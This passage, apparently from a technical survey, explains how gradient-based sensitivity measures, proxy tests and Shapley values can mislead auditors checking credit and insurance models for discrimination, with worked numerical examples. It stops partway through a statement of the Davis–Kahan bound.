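The constant C in the Poincaré inequality grows quickly when an input's values form separate groups. In the earlier example of small and large loans, the output varied but every slope in the sample was zero, so no finite C could satisfy the inequality. The inequality requires connected support, as *Gradient-based collective and structured nonlinear dimension reduction with quadratic surrogates* (2026) notes.

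A gap that contains a few inputs is nearly as bad. Suppose an input comes from two equally large groups, both normal with standard deviation 1, centred at −3 and 3. Let f(x) = σ(6x), which rises from about 0 to about 1 near x = 0. The output variance is 0.249, but few inputs lie where the function is steep, so the mean squared slope is only 0.0051 and C must be at least 49. If the groups are centred at −5 and 5 and f(x) = σ(10x), C must be at least 86,000. Standardising the input divides these lower bounds by the input's variance, which is 10 in the first case and 26 in the second.

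| Distribution of a standardised input | Constant C | Mean squared slope that guarantees an index of at most 5%, if the output variance is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.05 |
| Uniform | 1.22 | 0.041 |
| Double exponential | 2 | 0.025 |
| Two normal groups, centres 6 standard deviations apart | At least 4.9 | No more than 0.010 |
| Two normal groups, centres 10 standard deviations apart | At least 3,300 | No more than 0.000015 |
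| Two values only | None | None |

(The distances between centres are in standard deviations of a single group.)

Muckenhoupt's criterion, which Roustant and colleagues explain, shows where the growth comes from. Let the input have density ρ and median m. Each point x above m gives a product, the probability that the input exceeds x times the integral of 1/ρ from m to x, and points below m give the mirror-image product. If B is the largest product on either side, C lies between B/2 and 4B. Where the density is nearly zero, 1/ρ is very large, so a gap with many inputs beyond it makes B, and therefore C, large.

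For two normal groups with the same covariance, *Poincaré and log-Sobolev inequalities for mixtures* (2018) gives an upper bound on the constant that grows exponentially with the squared distance between the centres, and notes that such a factor is unavoidable in general. The size of the smaller group matters less. *On fine properties of mixtures with respect to concentration of measure* (2008) shows that for groups centred at −a and a, the constant can stay bounded as the smaller group's share shrinks to zero. So the constant can be moderate when the data include a small minority whose values overlap with everyone else's.

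### Two-valued inputs and saturation

Many protected attributes appear in the data as a column with two values. Let a be −1 for half the applicants and 1 for the other half, and let

f = σ(20a).

The output is about 0.000000002 for the first group and 0.999999998 for the second. But the sigmoid is saturated, or nearly flat, at both values. Its slope there is 20σ(20)(1 − σ(20)), or about 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, so the mean squared slope is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. The attribute completely determines the output, so its total index is 1. For the bound to hold, C would have to be at least 1.5 × 10¹⁴. Replacing 20 with larger numbers increases the required C without limit.

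The eigenvectors of M are no more reliable here. If we add a term 0.001x₂, where x₂ is an independent standard normal input, the mean squared slope along x₂ is 10⁻⁶. This is hundreds of millions of times the value for a, so the leading eigenvector points along x₂, even though a accounts for more than 99.999% of the output variance.

The slope at a = 1 describes a move to a value such as 1.001, which no applicant has. The function 1/2 + a/2 agrees with σ(20a) to within 0.000000003 for every possible applicant, but its mean squared slope is 0.25. Slopes can also be large when the column has no effect on any applicant's output. The function sin(πa) is zero at both −1 and 1, so it gives everyone the same output, but its mean squared slope is π², or about 9.9. For the sums of products in the previous section, the slope was always half the change in output from switching the column. This need not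 hold for a neural network, which can curve between the two values.

The remedy is to switch the attribute's value in each record and compare the outputs. If Δ is the change in output and p is the share of applicants with a = 1, the total index is

T = p(1 − p) E[Δ²] / Var f(x),

because a redrawn value differs from the original with probability 2p(1 − p). For σ(20a), p is 1/2, Δ² is almost 1 and the output variance is almost 1/4, so T is 1, as it should be.

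Switching a column requires one additional query per record, however many other columns there are. The method has two larger drawbacks. The auditor has to know which column to switch, so can't use this method to find an unknown direction. And if the columns are correlated, the switched record may not resemble any real applicant.

The auditor should also report Δ itself, because the index gives small groups little weight. Suppose 1% of applicants have a recorded disability, and switching that column moves every score by 0.3. If the other columns contribute a variance of 0.04, the column's index is 2.2%. An analyst who used the 5% cutoff would call the column unimportant, even though switching it could change the decision for many of those applicants.

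Some saturation disappears if the auditor differentiates the model's logit instead of its probability. The logit is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is now the predicted probability. For σ(20a), the logit is 20a and its squared slope is 400. The slope of the probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit, so when p is 0.99 it is about a hundredth of the logit's slope.

But logits can exaggerate differences that have no practical effect. Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 changes the logit by 4.6, about as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.99, although hardly any lender would treat applicants at 0.99 and 0.9999 differently. Logits also don't help if the saturation occurs in a hidden layer. And if a system rounds its probabilities to four decimals, it returns 1.0000 for many applicants, and the auditor can't recover their logits.

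### One-hot columns

A category with k values, such as a region, usually enters a model as k one-hot columns. The column for the applicant's region is 1 and the others are 0. Changing one column while holding the rest fixed produces an applicant who lives in two regions or none.

The slopes along single columns can therefore be arbitrary. Suppose a linear model with three regions gives each region's column a weight of 5 and subtracts 5 from the total. Exactly one of these columns is 1 for each applicant, so the terms always cancel and the region has no effect. But the squared slope along each column is 25. A developer could replace all the 5s with any other number without changing any real applicant's score.

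The auditor can instead switch the whole block from one region to another. Trying every alternative takes k − 1 additional queries per record, or 999 for a thousand postcodes. To estimate the block's total index, the auditor needs only one random replacement per record, drawn in proportion to how common each region is. This estimate will be noisier, and rare regions will hardly appear in it.

### Hard thresholds and tree ensembles

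The Poincaré bound doesn't apply to decision trees or to models that output only approvals and refusals, because their outputs change in jumps. The bound requires that integrating the slope of f between two inputs gives the difference between their outputs. Continuity alone doesn't guarantee this. Roustant and colleagues cite the Cantor function, which rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere.

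*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) recommends finite steps for tree-based models, because most observations lie on a flat piece of the prediction function but a large enough step often crosses a split. An auditor might raise every applicant's monthly income by $500 and record the change in score. The spread of these changes also roughly indicates how many applicants crossed a split. The R package *fmeffects* (2023) computes such differences.

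An estimated gradient can be zero because the step used to compute it is too small. Suppose a model outputs 1 when standardised income is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and income is normal. The auditor takes 1,000 applicants, adds h to each income, divides the change in output by h, and averages the squares. With h = 0.001, about two thirds of samples of this size contain no applicant who crosses the threshold, so the result is exactly zero. In the remaining samples, the result is at least 1,000. With h = 0.5, about 19% of applicants cross, and the result is usually close to 0.77. The expected value grows like 1/h as h shrinks, so no choice of h is correct in general. The auditor should choose h to match a meaningful change in that column, and report that choice.

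*The Global Active Subspace Method* (Yue and Ökten, 2023) avoids choosing a step by redrawing each input from its distribution and dividing the change in output by the change in the input. It then averages the outer products of these quotients. The method performed well on rough and noisy functions, but the average is infinite for a function with a jump, because two draws can lie very close together on opposite sides of the jump. Yue and Ökten note that without the division, the diagonal of their matrix would give the total Sobol indices, up to a constant factor. Leaving out the division is safer for models with jumps or two-valued inputs.

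Finite steps along single columns also lose the OPG matrix's guarantee of finding only directions the model uses. Let f(x) = (x₁ + 2x₂)² and s = x₁ + 2x₂. Raising x₁ by 1 changes the output by 2s + 1, and raising x₂ by 1 changes it by 4s + 4. The vector of these changes, (2s + 1, 4s + 4), is not a multiple of the used direction (1, 2). Its component along the unused direction (2, −1)/√5 has a mean square of 0.8, compared with about 116 along the used direction if the inputs are standard normal. The error is small here, but it grows with the step size and the curvature of f.

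If the auditor moves the input along (2, −1)/√5, the output doesn't change, so a step along a named direction has no such error. *Computing Active Subspaces Efficiently with Gradient Sketching* (2015) points out that estimating the slope along one direction takes only two queries, regardless of the number of inputs m, while estimating the full gradient by one-sided differences takes m + 1.

Some researchers also estimate gradients from tree models. *TrIM* (2024) applies difference quotients to a Mondrian forest, which splits its inputs at random. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* (2025) does the same with a forest, then uses the resulting matrix to transform the inputs before training another forest. *Regression Trees Know Calculus* (2024) extracts gradient estimates from single trees with constant leaves. All three methods are meant to recover the slopes of a smooth function that the trees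 approximate. Those slopes help show which directions the data support, but an auditor of a deployed forest needs to know how the forest's own output jumps.

### Smoothing and local linear fits

Another remedy is to average the slope over a neighbourhood of each input by adding Gaussian noise, as in the smoothed OPG estimator. The noise has to be wide enough to reach the region where the prediction changes. For σ(20a) at a = 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives an average slope of 0.24, but a standard deviation of 0.2 gives only about 0.0001. Johnson (2018), in *Convergence of the Poincaré constant*, proves that adding a little normal noise to a discrete variable makes its constant C finite, but C can still be too large to be useful. If the noise around −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.2, C is at least 3,400. With wide noise, the audit includes many values of a that no applicant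 has.

For ordinary numerical columns, the auditor can query the model at random points within a distance r of each record, fit a local linear model to the outputs, and use its slopes in place of the gradient. *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* (2014) notes that such fits tolerate noise in the outputs better than finite differences do, provided there are more points than coefficients. With 50 columns, the fit has 51 coefficients, including the intercept, so each record needs at least 52 queries.

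*Surrogate Active Subspaces for Jump-Discontinuous Functions* (Wycoff, 2023) studied these fits because simulations of refugee movements add up many individual yes-or-no choices, so their outputs jump. With enough queries around each record, the fitted slopes lie in the used subspace even if the function has jumps, which is an advantage over steps along single columns. As the radius r shrinks, the slopes approach the gradient where the function is smooth but grow without limit near a jump. For one input and a jump of size 1, the mean squared slope is approximately 0.6ρ/r, where ρ is the density of inputs at the jump, so halving r approximately doubles it.

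This makes comparisons between inputs depend on the amount of data. Wycoff's example has two inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1. The output is

6(x₂ − 0.5)², plus 1 if x₁ ≥ 0.5.

The jump in x₁ accounts for 56% of the output variance and the smooth term in x₂ for 44%. Wycoff fitted a smooth statistical model to random samples of this function and computed that model's mean squared slopes. These consistently ranked x₂ as more important with 30 points or fewer, and x₁ with 40 or more. As points were added, the fitted surface rose more steeply at the jump, while the slope along x₂ stabilized. With enough data, the smooth direction would look negligible beside the jump, although it would still account for 44% of the variance. An auditor who uses local fits should therefore fix r in advance and use the same value for every model being compared.

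### Steep slopes that change little

The opposite error is to treat a large mean squared slope as proof of a large effect. Let

f(x) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂),

with standard normal inputs. The slope along x₁ is 1. The slope along x₂ is 10 cos(1000x₂), whose mean square is about 50. The ripple therefore dominates M, much like the one in the previous section. But the sine term never exceeds 0.01 and adds only 0.00005 to the output variance, while x₁ contributes 1. The Poincaré bound still holds, but it only states that the index of x₂ is at most 50, and no index can exceed 1.

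Zahm and colleagues show that choosing directions by their mean squared slopes can be the worst choice. In sums of sines where the faster waves have smaller amplitudes, the columns with the largest mean squared slopes can be those that contribute least to the variance. They advise against using slopes to bound Sobol indices unless the function varies slowly.

A ripple this small can still matter to some people. If a lender approves applicants when f(x) is above 0, a change in x₂ can reverse the decision for the about 0.8% of applicants whose x₁ lies within 0.01 of zero. An auditor concerned with individual decisions should therefore also count how many decisions change.

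Steps much longer than the ripple's wavelength remove the false alarm. With a step of 0.5 along x₂, the output changes by at most 0.02, so the squared quotient is at most 0.0016 instead of about 50. But long steps can also miss real effects. If a model penalises applicants aged 60 to 62, changing an applicant's age from 55 to 65 shows no change in the output. Smoothing can also hide real effects. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 nearly eliminates the sine term, but it would also nearly eliminate any rapid variation that an auditor might care about.

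Estimating the total index directly avoids both errors, because it redraws an input and measures the change in the output itself. For 50 columns and 1,000 records, this takes 51,000 queries. Gradients are still useful for screening, since automatic differentiation covers every column and every combination of columns in one calculation. *Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions* (Roustant, Lüthen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The method writes f as a sum of basis functions, estimates the coefficients from outputs and gradients together, and calculates the Sobol indices from the squared coefficients. In a flood model, it gave accurate indices from limited data. It assumes independent inputs and a gradient that exists everywhere, so it suits a smooth network with numerical inputs better than a forest or a model with many one-hot columns.

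## Does a zero gradient clear a model of using a protected attribute?

A zero gradient along a protected column, or no change in the output when the auditor switches that column's value, shows only that the predictor does not use the column directly. Other columns may carry the same information.

Suppose a lender codes sex as a = −1 or a = 1, with half the applicants in each group, and also records a standardised measure of unbroken employment,

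x₂ = 0.8a + 0.6e,

where e is standard normal noise independent of a. The correlation between x₂ and a is 0.8. Let the predictor be f = x₂. Its slope along a is zero at every input, and switching a changes nobody's score. But the output has a correlation of 0.8 with a, and if the lender approves scores above 0, it approves 91% of one group and 9% of the other.

### Direct use, proxies and unequal outcomes

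A predictor uses the protected attribute *a* directly if changing *a* alone can change the output. It uses a proxy if it depends on some other combination of inputs that carries information about *a*. Outcomes are unequal if the outputs have different distributions in different groups.

An OPG audit tests whether a model uses the protected attribute a directly. It also helps identify proxies by finding the directions the model uses, but the auditor still needs records that include a to find out how those directions relate to it. Checking for unequal outcomes requires only the model's outputs and each person's group.

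A predictor that uses a proxy need not produce unequal outcomes. For example, f = x₂² depends only on x₂, which still has a correlation of 0.8 with a. But x₂ in one group has the same distribution as −x₂ in the other, so x₂² has the same distribution in both.

*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) treats the choice of a fairness criterion as a choice of sensitivity measure. For f = x₂, the total Sobol index of a is zero if the auditor redraws a and keeps x₂ fixed, but 64% of the output variance lies between the two groups. If the inputs were independent, that share could not exceed the total index.

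### From what the model uses to what its output goes with

For a linear predictor f(x) = wᵀx, the gradient is w. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, then

Cov(x, f(x)) = Σw.

With the columns in the order (a, x₂), the lender's Σ has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and w is (0, 1), so Σw is (0.8, 1). The 0 in w shows that the model does not use a, but the 0.8 in Σw shows that its output is still correlated with a. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues call Σw the linear activation pattern in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) and trace it to 2014 work by Stefan Haufe and others.

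If the inputs are jointly normal, Stein's lemma extends the formula to nonlinear predictors, with the mean gradient in place of w. An auditor can also multiply Σ by each eigenvector v of the OPG matrix to get the covariance of vᵀx with every column. If the model does not take a as an input, the auditor adds a column for a to the records and sets its slope to zero.

Correlating the scores directly with the protected attribute a is simpler, but starting from the gradient shows where the correlation comes from. For a linear predictor, the covariance between a and the output is the sum of wᵢCov(a, xᵢ) over the columns, so the auditor can see which columns contribute most and which offset each other.

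The output can be related to a protected attribute even when their covariance is zero. Suppose a is age instead of sex, standardised and jointly normal with x₂, and let f = x₂². The mean gradient is zero, and so is the covariance between age and the output. But the average output at age a is 0.64a² + 0.36, which is 0.36 at the average age and 2.92 at two standard deviations above or below it.

SIR standardises the inputs to make the same conversion in reverse, from the inputs associated with the output to the inputs the model uses. But this requires a linearity condition that fails for a two-valued attribute with a strong proxy. In the lender's data, the average of a at a given x₂ follows an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. With narrow slices, SIR gives the combination a − 0.8x₂ an eigenvalue of about 0.26, even though f ignores a. An auditor who knows that the model does not take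 a as an input should leave a out of the SIR calculation, then correlate it with the estimated directions.

### Measuring influence through proxies

*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) measures how much accuracy a model loses when the information about a is removed from all the other columns. Its example is redlining, where lenders left race out of their decisions but used postcodes in segregated cities. For a numerical column, the method shifts each group's distribution to a common one and keeps everyone's rank within their own group. In the lender's data, this turns x₂ into 0.6e. The model needs no retraining, so the method works with query access alone.

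The method treats one column at a time, so it can miss information that only a combination of columns carries. Suppose two independent columns x₁ and x₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and a = x₁x₃. Each column has the same distribution in both groups, so the method changes neither column. A model that computes x₁x₃ reproduces a exactly and loses no accuracy.

Measuring influence by accuracy can also give the wrong sign. Suppose an applicant repays exactly when e is positive. The lender's rule, which approves when x₂ is positive, is right for 59% of applicants. After the method removes a from x₂, the rule is right for everyone. Measured influence, the drop in accuracy when a is removed, is therefore −41 percentage points, even though the model approves 91% of one group and 9% of the other. An auditor should also record how much the outputs change.

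Another approach is to look for proxies inside the model. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) applies this to models written as programs and includes algorithms that remove the proxies. According to the paper, a strong correlation is not enough in American law, which does not treat a voluntary attribute such as hairstyle as a proxy for race and may excuse other proxies for business necessity.

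Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) work out the linear case in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*. A component of the model Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ is any sum Σᵢ αᵢβᵢxᵢ with every αᵢ between 0 and 1. Its association is its squared correlation with the protected attribute a, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output. The model has proxy use if some component's association and influence both exceed a chosen threshold for each. Searching over all components is a tractable optimisation problem, and the auditor can exempt a column whose use is justified.

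Under this definition, a model can contain a proxy that the OPG matrix does not show. Let x₃ = 0.8a + 0.6e′, with e′ another independent noise term, and let f = x₂ − x₃. The a terms cancel, so the output is independent of a, and the only direction the model uses is uncorrelated with it. But the component x₂ has an association of 0.64 with a and an influence of 1.39 on the output. Yeom and colleagues want to detect such cases because a developer can hide discrimination by offsetting it. In their example, someone arbitrarily lowers the risk scores of some members of a disadvantaged group until the group averages match, but the members whose scores stayed the same are still treated unfairly.

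### How much of a slope is due to the proxy?

A permitted column can predict the outcome in its own right and also stand in for a protected attribute, so only part of its slope may be objectionable. Research on insurance pricing has tried to measure that part. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, use an example with one permitted column X, uniform between 0 and 1, and a protected attribute D that equals 1 with probability X and 0 otherwise. Expected claims are

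1/2 + X + D.

The best price that leaves out D replaces D with its average at each X, which gives 1/2 + 2X. This price rises by 2 per unit of X, although claims rise by only 1 within each group.

Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, split such a slope in two. Let μ(x, d) be expected claims for a customer with permitted columns x in group d, and let h(x) be the probability that D = 1 at x. The proxy part of the slope along column i is

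∂h(x)/∂xᵢ · (μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0)).

The direct part averages the slopes of μ(x, 0) and μ(x, 1), weighted by the probability of each group at x. The other part is zero if the column carries no further information about D or if the groups have the same expected claims. In the example, both parts are 1.

Abootalebi and colleagues applied this to motor insurance, with gender as the protected attribute and age as the permitted column. The proxy part was much smaller than the direct part. When they redrew gender to make its link with age about ten times steeper, the proxy part grew about tenfold but remained smaller than the direct part. They also examined a portfolio of 172,559 policies with categorical columns, changing one category at a time for 1,000 customers. The median direct change was 9.6% of the average premium, and the median proxy change was 0.24%. The most influential category lowered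 predicted claims directly, but its proxy effect, through its association with being a woman, raised them slightly.

The split applies to prices built from estimates of μ and h. For an arbitrary price, Lindholm and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest price that avoids proxy discrimination. Such a price is a constant plus a weighted sum of μ(x, 0) and μ(x, 1), with non-negative weights that do not depend on x and add up to at most 1. They divide the mean squared distance by the variance of the price. The result is 1/4 for the price 1/2 + 2X and 0 for the price 1 + X. Moving to the second price halves the gap between the groups' average premiums, from 2/3 to 1/3, but group membership still accounts for a third of the price variance. On real motor insurance data, they found substantial proxy discrimination for one ethnic group.

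An auditor cannot use the OPG matrix to tell the objectionable price from the acceptable one, because both depend on X alone and differ only in slope. The evidence needed to distinguish them comes from claims records that include the protected attribute for at least some customers.

*Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing* (Miao and Pesenti, 2026) defines fairness by a zero derivative, but of a different function. It requires that the price for a given set of permitted columns not change when the distribution of the protected attribute is stretched slightly. Suppose the loss is x + d, where d is the protected attribute, and the price is the expected loss. The derivative of the price with respect to the stretch is then the average of d among customers with permitted columns x. If d is age minus the overall mean age, this derivative is zero wherever the average age of those customers equals the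 overall mean, although the slope of the loss along d is 1 everywhere.

### Suppressor variables

A large gradient along a protected attribute can also mislead. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may need age to interpret the reading. Age is then a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the label but improves predictions by removing noise from another input.

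Suppose the reading is x₁ = y + b, where y is the part related to the disease, b is the baseline for the patient's age, and the two are independent with variance 1. The predictor f = x₁ − b recovers y exactly. Its slope along b is −1, as steep as its slope along x₁, but its output is independent of b. If a rule against using age made the developer drop b, the best remaining predictor would be x₁/2, whose output has a correlation of 0.71 with b, so the rule would create an association between age and the scores.

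Wilming and colleagues analyse a more general version, in which two classes differ only in the mean of x₁ and the noise in x₁ has correlation c with x₂. The best classifier gives x₂ a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of x₁, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the weight of x₂, which is unrelated to the class, is slightly larger in magnitude than the weight of x₁. Gradients and permutation importance both assign x₂ a nonzero value, while multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix assigns it a value of zero.

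Haufe and colleagues therefore question whether a model that cancels an attribute "uses" it at all. Under Yeom and colleagues' definition, the model has strong proxy use for any thresholds, because the baseline b is a component of f with association 1 and influence 1. The disagreement is about what the rule should prohibit. The model violates a rule against taking age into account, since two patients with the same reading and different ages receive different scores, but it satisfies a rule against unequal average scores, since the average score is the same at every age.

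The cancellation also depends on the population, so a suppressor in the training data can cause unequal outcomes when the model is deployed. For example, if a hospital installs a device that already adjusts its readings for age, then x₁ = y and the same predictor computes y − b, which has a correlation of −0.71 with b.

Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should assign importance to an input only if the input is statistically associated with the label. But checking inputs one at a time can miss inputs that matter only in combination. In the earlier example x₁x₂, neither input alone is correlated with the product, so the covariance step gives zero for both. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the same objection to one-at-a-time measures and argues that telling a suppressor from an informative input requires knowing what causes what. In the medical example, age and disease both affect the reading,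 and age becomes informative about the disease only once the reading is known.

### When two columns are copies

Suppose x₂ is a protected attribute and x₁ is a permitted attribute that equals it in every record. The predictors x₁, x₂ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ then produce the same scores on the data, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4). The mean squared slope along the protected column is therefore 0, 1 or 16, depending on which predictor training produced.

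As with the monthly and annual income columns, the auditor cannot tell from the data which one is right, and there is no central subspace. The copies violate Yuan and colleagues' condition that the support be open and convex, because the records fill only a line, which is convex but not open in the plane. Each predictor still has a definite used subspace, but the auditor can find it only by querying inputs that no applicant has, such as (1, 0).

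If the columns are only near-copies, with a correlation of 0.99, the sampling variance of each weight in a linear regression is about 50 times its value with uncorrelated columns, so retraining on new records can move much of the weight from one column to the other. The predictors' scores also begin to differ. If both columns have variance 1, the difference between the scores x₁ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.57.

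All three predictors have the same slope, 0.71, along (1, 1)/√2, which is the only direction in which the data vary when the two columns are exact copies. They also have the same product Σw, which is (1, 1) when each column has variance 1. So the auditor can still determine how the score changes across real applicants, and only the division of weight between the two columns is arbitrary.

### Units and the covariance-scaled matrix

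The eigenvalues of the OPG matrix depend on the units of the inputs. Let x₁ be monthly income in thousands of dollars and x₂ account age in decades, both measured from their averages, independent and normal with standard deviation 1. For

f(x) = x₁² + x₂²/2,

the OPG matrix is diag(4, 1), and income comes first. If the lender records income in hundreds of dollars, each slope along income is a tenth as large and the matrix becomes diag(0.04, 1). Account age now comes first, although every score is the same.

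If z = Bx for an invertible matrix B, the OPG matrix M becomes B⁻ᵀMB⁻¹. Its rank stays the same and its span transforms by B⁻ᵀ, as before, but its eigenvalues do not transform by a similarly simple rule. An auditor who keeps only the leading eigenvector may therefore reach a different conclusion after a change of units.

The remedy is to compute

M* = Σ^(1/2) M Σ^(1/2),

which is the OPG matrix for standardised inputs. Its eigenvalues equal those of ΣM. Under the change to z, ΣM becomes B(ΣM)B⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues, so units no longer matter. In the income example, they are 4 and 1 in either unit. Each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope per standard deviation of the inputs along that direction.

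The entries of M* do not refer to the original columns. For the lender's f = x₂, M is diag(0, 1), but the diagonal entries of M* are 0.2 and 0.8. An auditor who read the 0.2 as reliance on sex would be wrong. To interpret an eigenvector u of M*, the auditor should convert it in two ways:

- Σ^(−1/2)u gives the weights of the combination the model uses, here proportional to (0, 1).
- Σ^(1/2)u gives the covariance of that combination with each column, here proportional to (0.8, 1).

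For the copied columns, M* is the same for all three predictors. Σ has no inverse in this case, so the weights are not unique and the auditor can recover only the covariances.

The scaled matrix depends on the population as well as on f, and using it to compare columns assumes that a standard deviation is a fair unit. That assumption is doubtful for heavy-tailed columns, where a few extreme values determine the standard deviation, and for columns that mark small groups. For example, a 0/1 column that equals 1 for 1% of applicants has variance 0.0099, so scaling divides its mean squared slope by about 100. To examine one named column, the auditor can report the unscaled slope or, if the column has two values, the change in score when it switches between them.

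### Should an explanation follow the function or the data?

Researchers who explain individual predictions disagree about whether an attribute like the lender's a should receive any credit. Much of the dispute concerns Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging how much each one adds across every possible order of adding them. Computing these values requires predictions for cases where only some inputs are known. The interventional version fills in the unknown inputs from the whole population, ignoring the known ones, while the conditional version fills them in from people who share the known values.

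For f = x₂, the interventional value of a is zero and the conditional value is 0.4a. The conditional value averages what a adds over the two possible orders. Knowing a first moves the expected score from 0 to 0.8a, but a adds nothing once x₂ is known.

In the example with copied columns, the conditional version has the advantage of giving the same explanation for models that treat every real applicant identically. If the columns have mean zero and an applicant has x₁ = x₂ = 1, the interventional values for the three predictors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4), while the conditional values are (0.5, 0.5) for all three.

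*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both sides of the debate. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional version evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. A compromise keeps the interventional calculation but restricts it to realistic combinations. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) takes the strictest position on fidelity to the data and considers an explanation invalid if it uses any synthetic input outside the data distribution. By that standard, an auditor could not switch a protected attribute if doing so produced an unrealistic record.

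*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. This is the most convincing position for protected attributes. If the question is whether a lender's model took sex into account, the model's function determines the answer, and assigning 0.4 to *a* would be a mistake. If the question is why women and men receive different scores, an explanation that assigns zero to *a* leaves out the correlation that produces the difference. Ease of understanding may also matter. In the study in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a version that draws every unknown input independently as the clearest, even though it produces the most unrealistic combinations.

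An audit that examines only the function is easier to evade. A developer whose data contain a permitted copy of a protected column can move all the weight to the copy, which reduces the protected column's gradient to zero without changing any applicant's score. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, review demonstrations that developers can manipulate common explanation methods to conceal discrimination, and argue that explanations computed after training cannot certify a fair decision process without causal assumptions. The lender's example shows why such assumptions matter. Women might have shorter employment records because employers discriminated against them, or because this lender attracts women who are just starting work. The predictor, its gradients and the covariance matrix could be identical in both cases.

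## How is a named direction tested, and how is an unknown one found?

An auditor who already knows which direction to check, such as the column for sex or a weighted combination of columns that predicts it, only has to estimate an average. To find an unknown direction, the auditor needs the eigenvectors of the OPG matrix M, which can be badly wrong even when every entry of M is nearly right.

### A direction chosen in advance

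To estimate vᵀMv for a unit vector v, the auditor computes the slope along v at each input, squares it and averages the results. Suppose 2,000 inputs give squared slopes with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.10/√2,000, or about 0.0022, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.036 to 0.044. If the trace of M, which is the mean squared length of the gradient, is 1, then v accounts for about 4% of it. This calculation does not depend on the number of columns.

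With exact gradients, the auditor doesn't need a significance test to show the value is above zero, because a single nonzero slope proves that f depends on v. The interval indicates how large the value is, but only if the sample includes the inputs where the slope is large. Suppose the squared slope is 40 for one applicant in a thousand and zero for everyone else. The mean is 0.04, but about 14% of samples of 2,000 contain no applicant with a nonzero slope. In those samples, every slope is zero and the interval has no width. From 2,000 zeros, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.15% of inputs have a nonzero slope.

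An overall average can also hide where a column matters. *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of an input that has no effect below zero and a significant effect above zero. The auditor should therefore also average the squared slopes within ranges and groups.

For an auditor without gradients, *Testing predictor contributions in sufficient dimension reduction* describes a test based on sliced inverse regression (SIR). It measures how much of the SIR matrix lies in the columns being tested, and the auditor doesn't need to know how many directions there are. But it can miss any column that SIR misses, such as either input of the product x₁x₂.

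### Comparison with retrained models and random directions

A trained network has some slope along almost every column, including irrelevant ones. *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (Horel and Giesecke, 2019) uses the network's mean squared slope along a column to test whether the regression function depends on that column. In its simulation of 100,000 records, seven of the eight columns affected the response. The mean squared slope was 1.31 for the strongest column, 0.0101 for the weakest relevant one and 0.0000042 for the irrelevant one. The network therefore uses the eighth column very slightly, although the data do not support it.

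The value that chance alone would produce is hard to calculate. A mean of squares cannot be negative, so its distribution for an irrelevant column is skewed. Horel and Giesecke prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, this distribution approaches a mixture of chi-square distributions, which they compute in two ways. The first adds columns of pure noise to the data to set the scale. It wrongly flagged the irrelevant column in 35% of 250 simulated data sets, although the nominal rate was 5%. The second uses random networks and never flagged that column.

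A simpler baseline is to shuffle the protected column among the training records, retrain the model and measure the slope again. If the auditor shuffles and retrains 19 times and the original slope is the largest of the 20 values, the chance of that happening with an irrelevant column is 1 in 20. *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (2023) also uses resampling to estimate how a statistic based on partial derivatives behaves when there is no association.

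This reasoning fails if the protected column is correlated with the others, because shuffling removes that correlation too. The weights of near-copies vary by chance much more than the weight of a shuffled column, so the baseline would be far too low.

Retraining shows whether the data support a dependence or it is an accident of training. An accidental origin does not excuse the dependence, because the deployed model treats applicants the same way in either case. Significance also becomes uninformative in large data sets, so the size of the slope is more useful. For example, Horel and Giesecke found that 64 of 68 columns significantly affected the price in records of 76,247 house sales.

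The auditor can also compare v with random directions to see whether the model relies on v more than on an arbitrary mixture of columns. The average of vᵀMv over all unit vectors is the trace of M divided by the number of columns, which is 0.02 for a trace of 1 and 50 columns. A value of 0.04 is twice that average, but how rare it is depends on the model. If the model uses only one direction, about 16% of random directions score above 0.04, and if its slopes are equally large in every direction, none do. A protected column can score below the average and still change decisions.

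### Eigenvalue gaps

Let M̂ be the estimate of M, and let ‖M̂ − M‖ be the largest error that M̂ makes in the mean squared slope along any unit vector. If the auditor has named v, the error in vᵀMv is at most this amount. Eigenvectors have no such protection. The standard bound on their error is the Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970, which Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, restate in a more convenient form. The angle θ between the j-th eigenvector of M and its estimate satisfies

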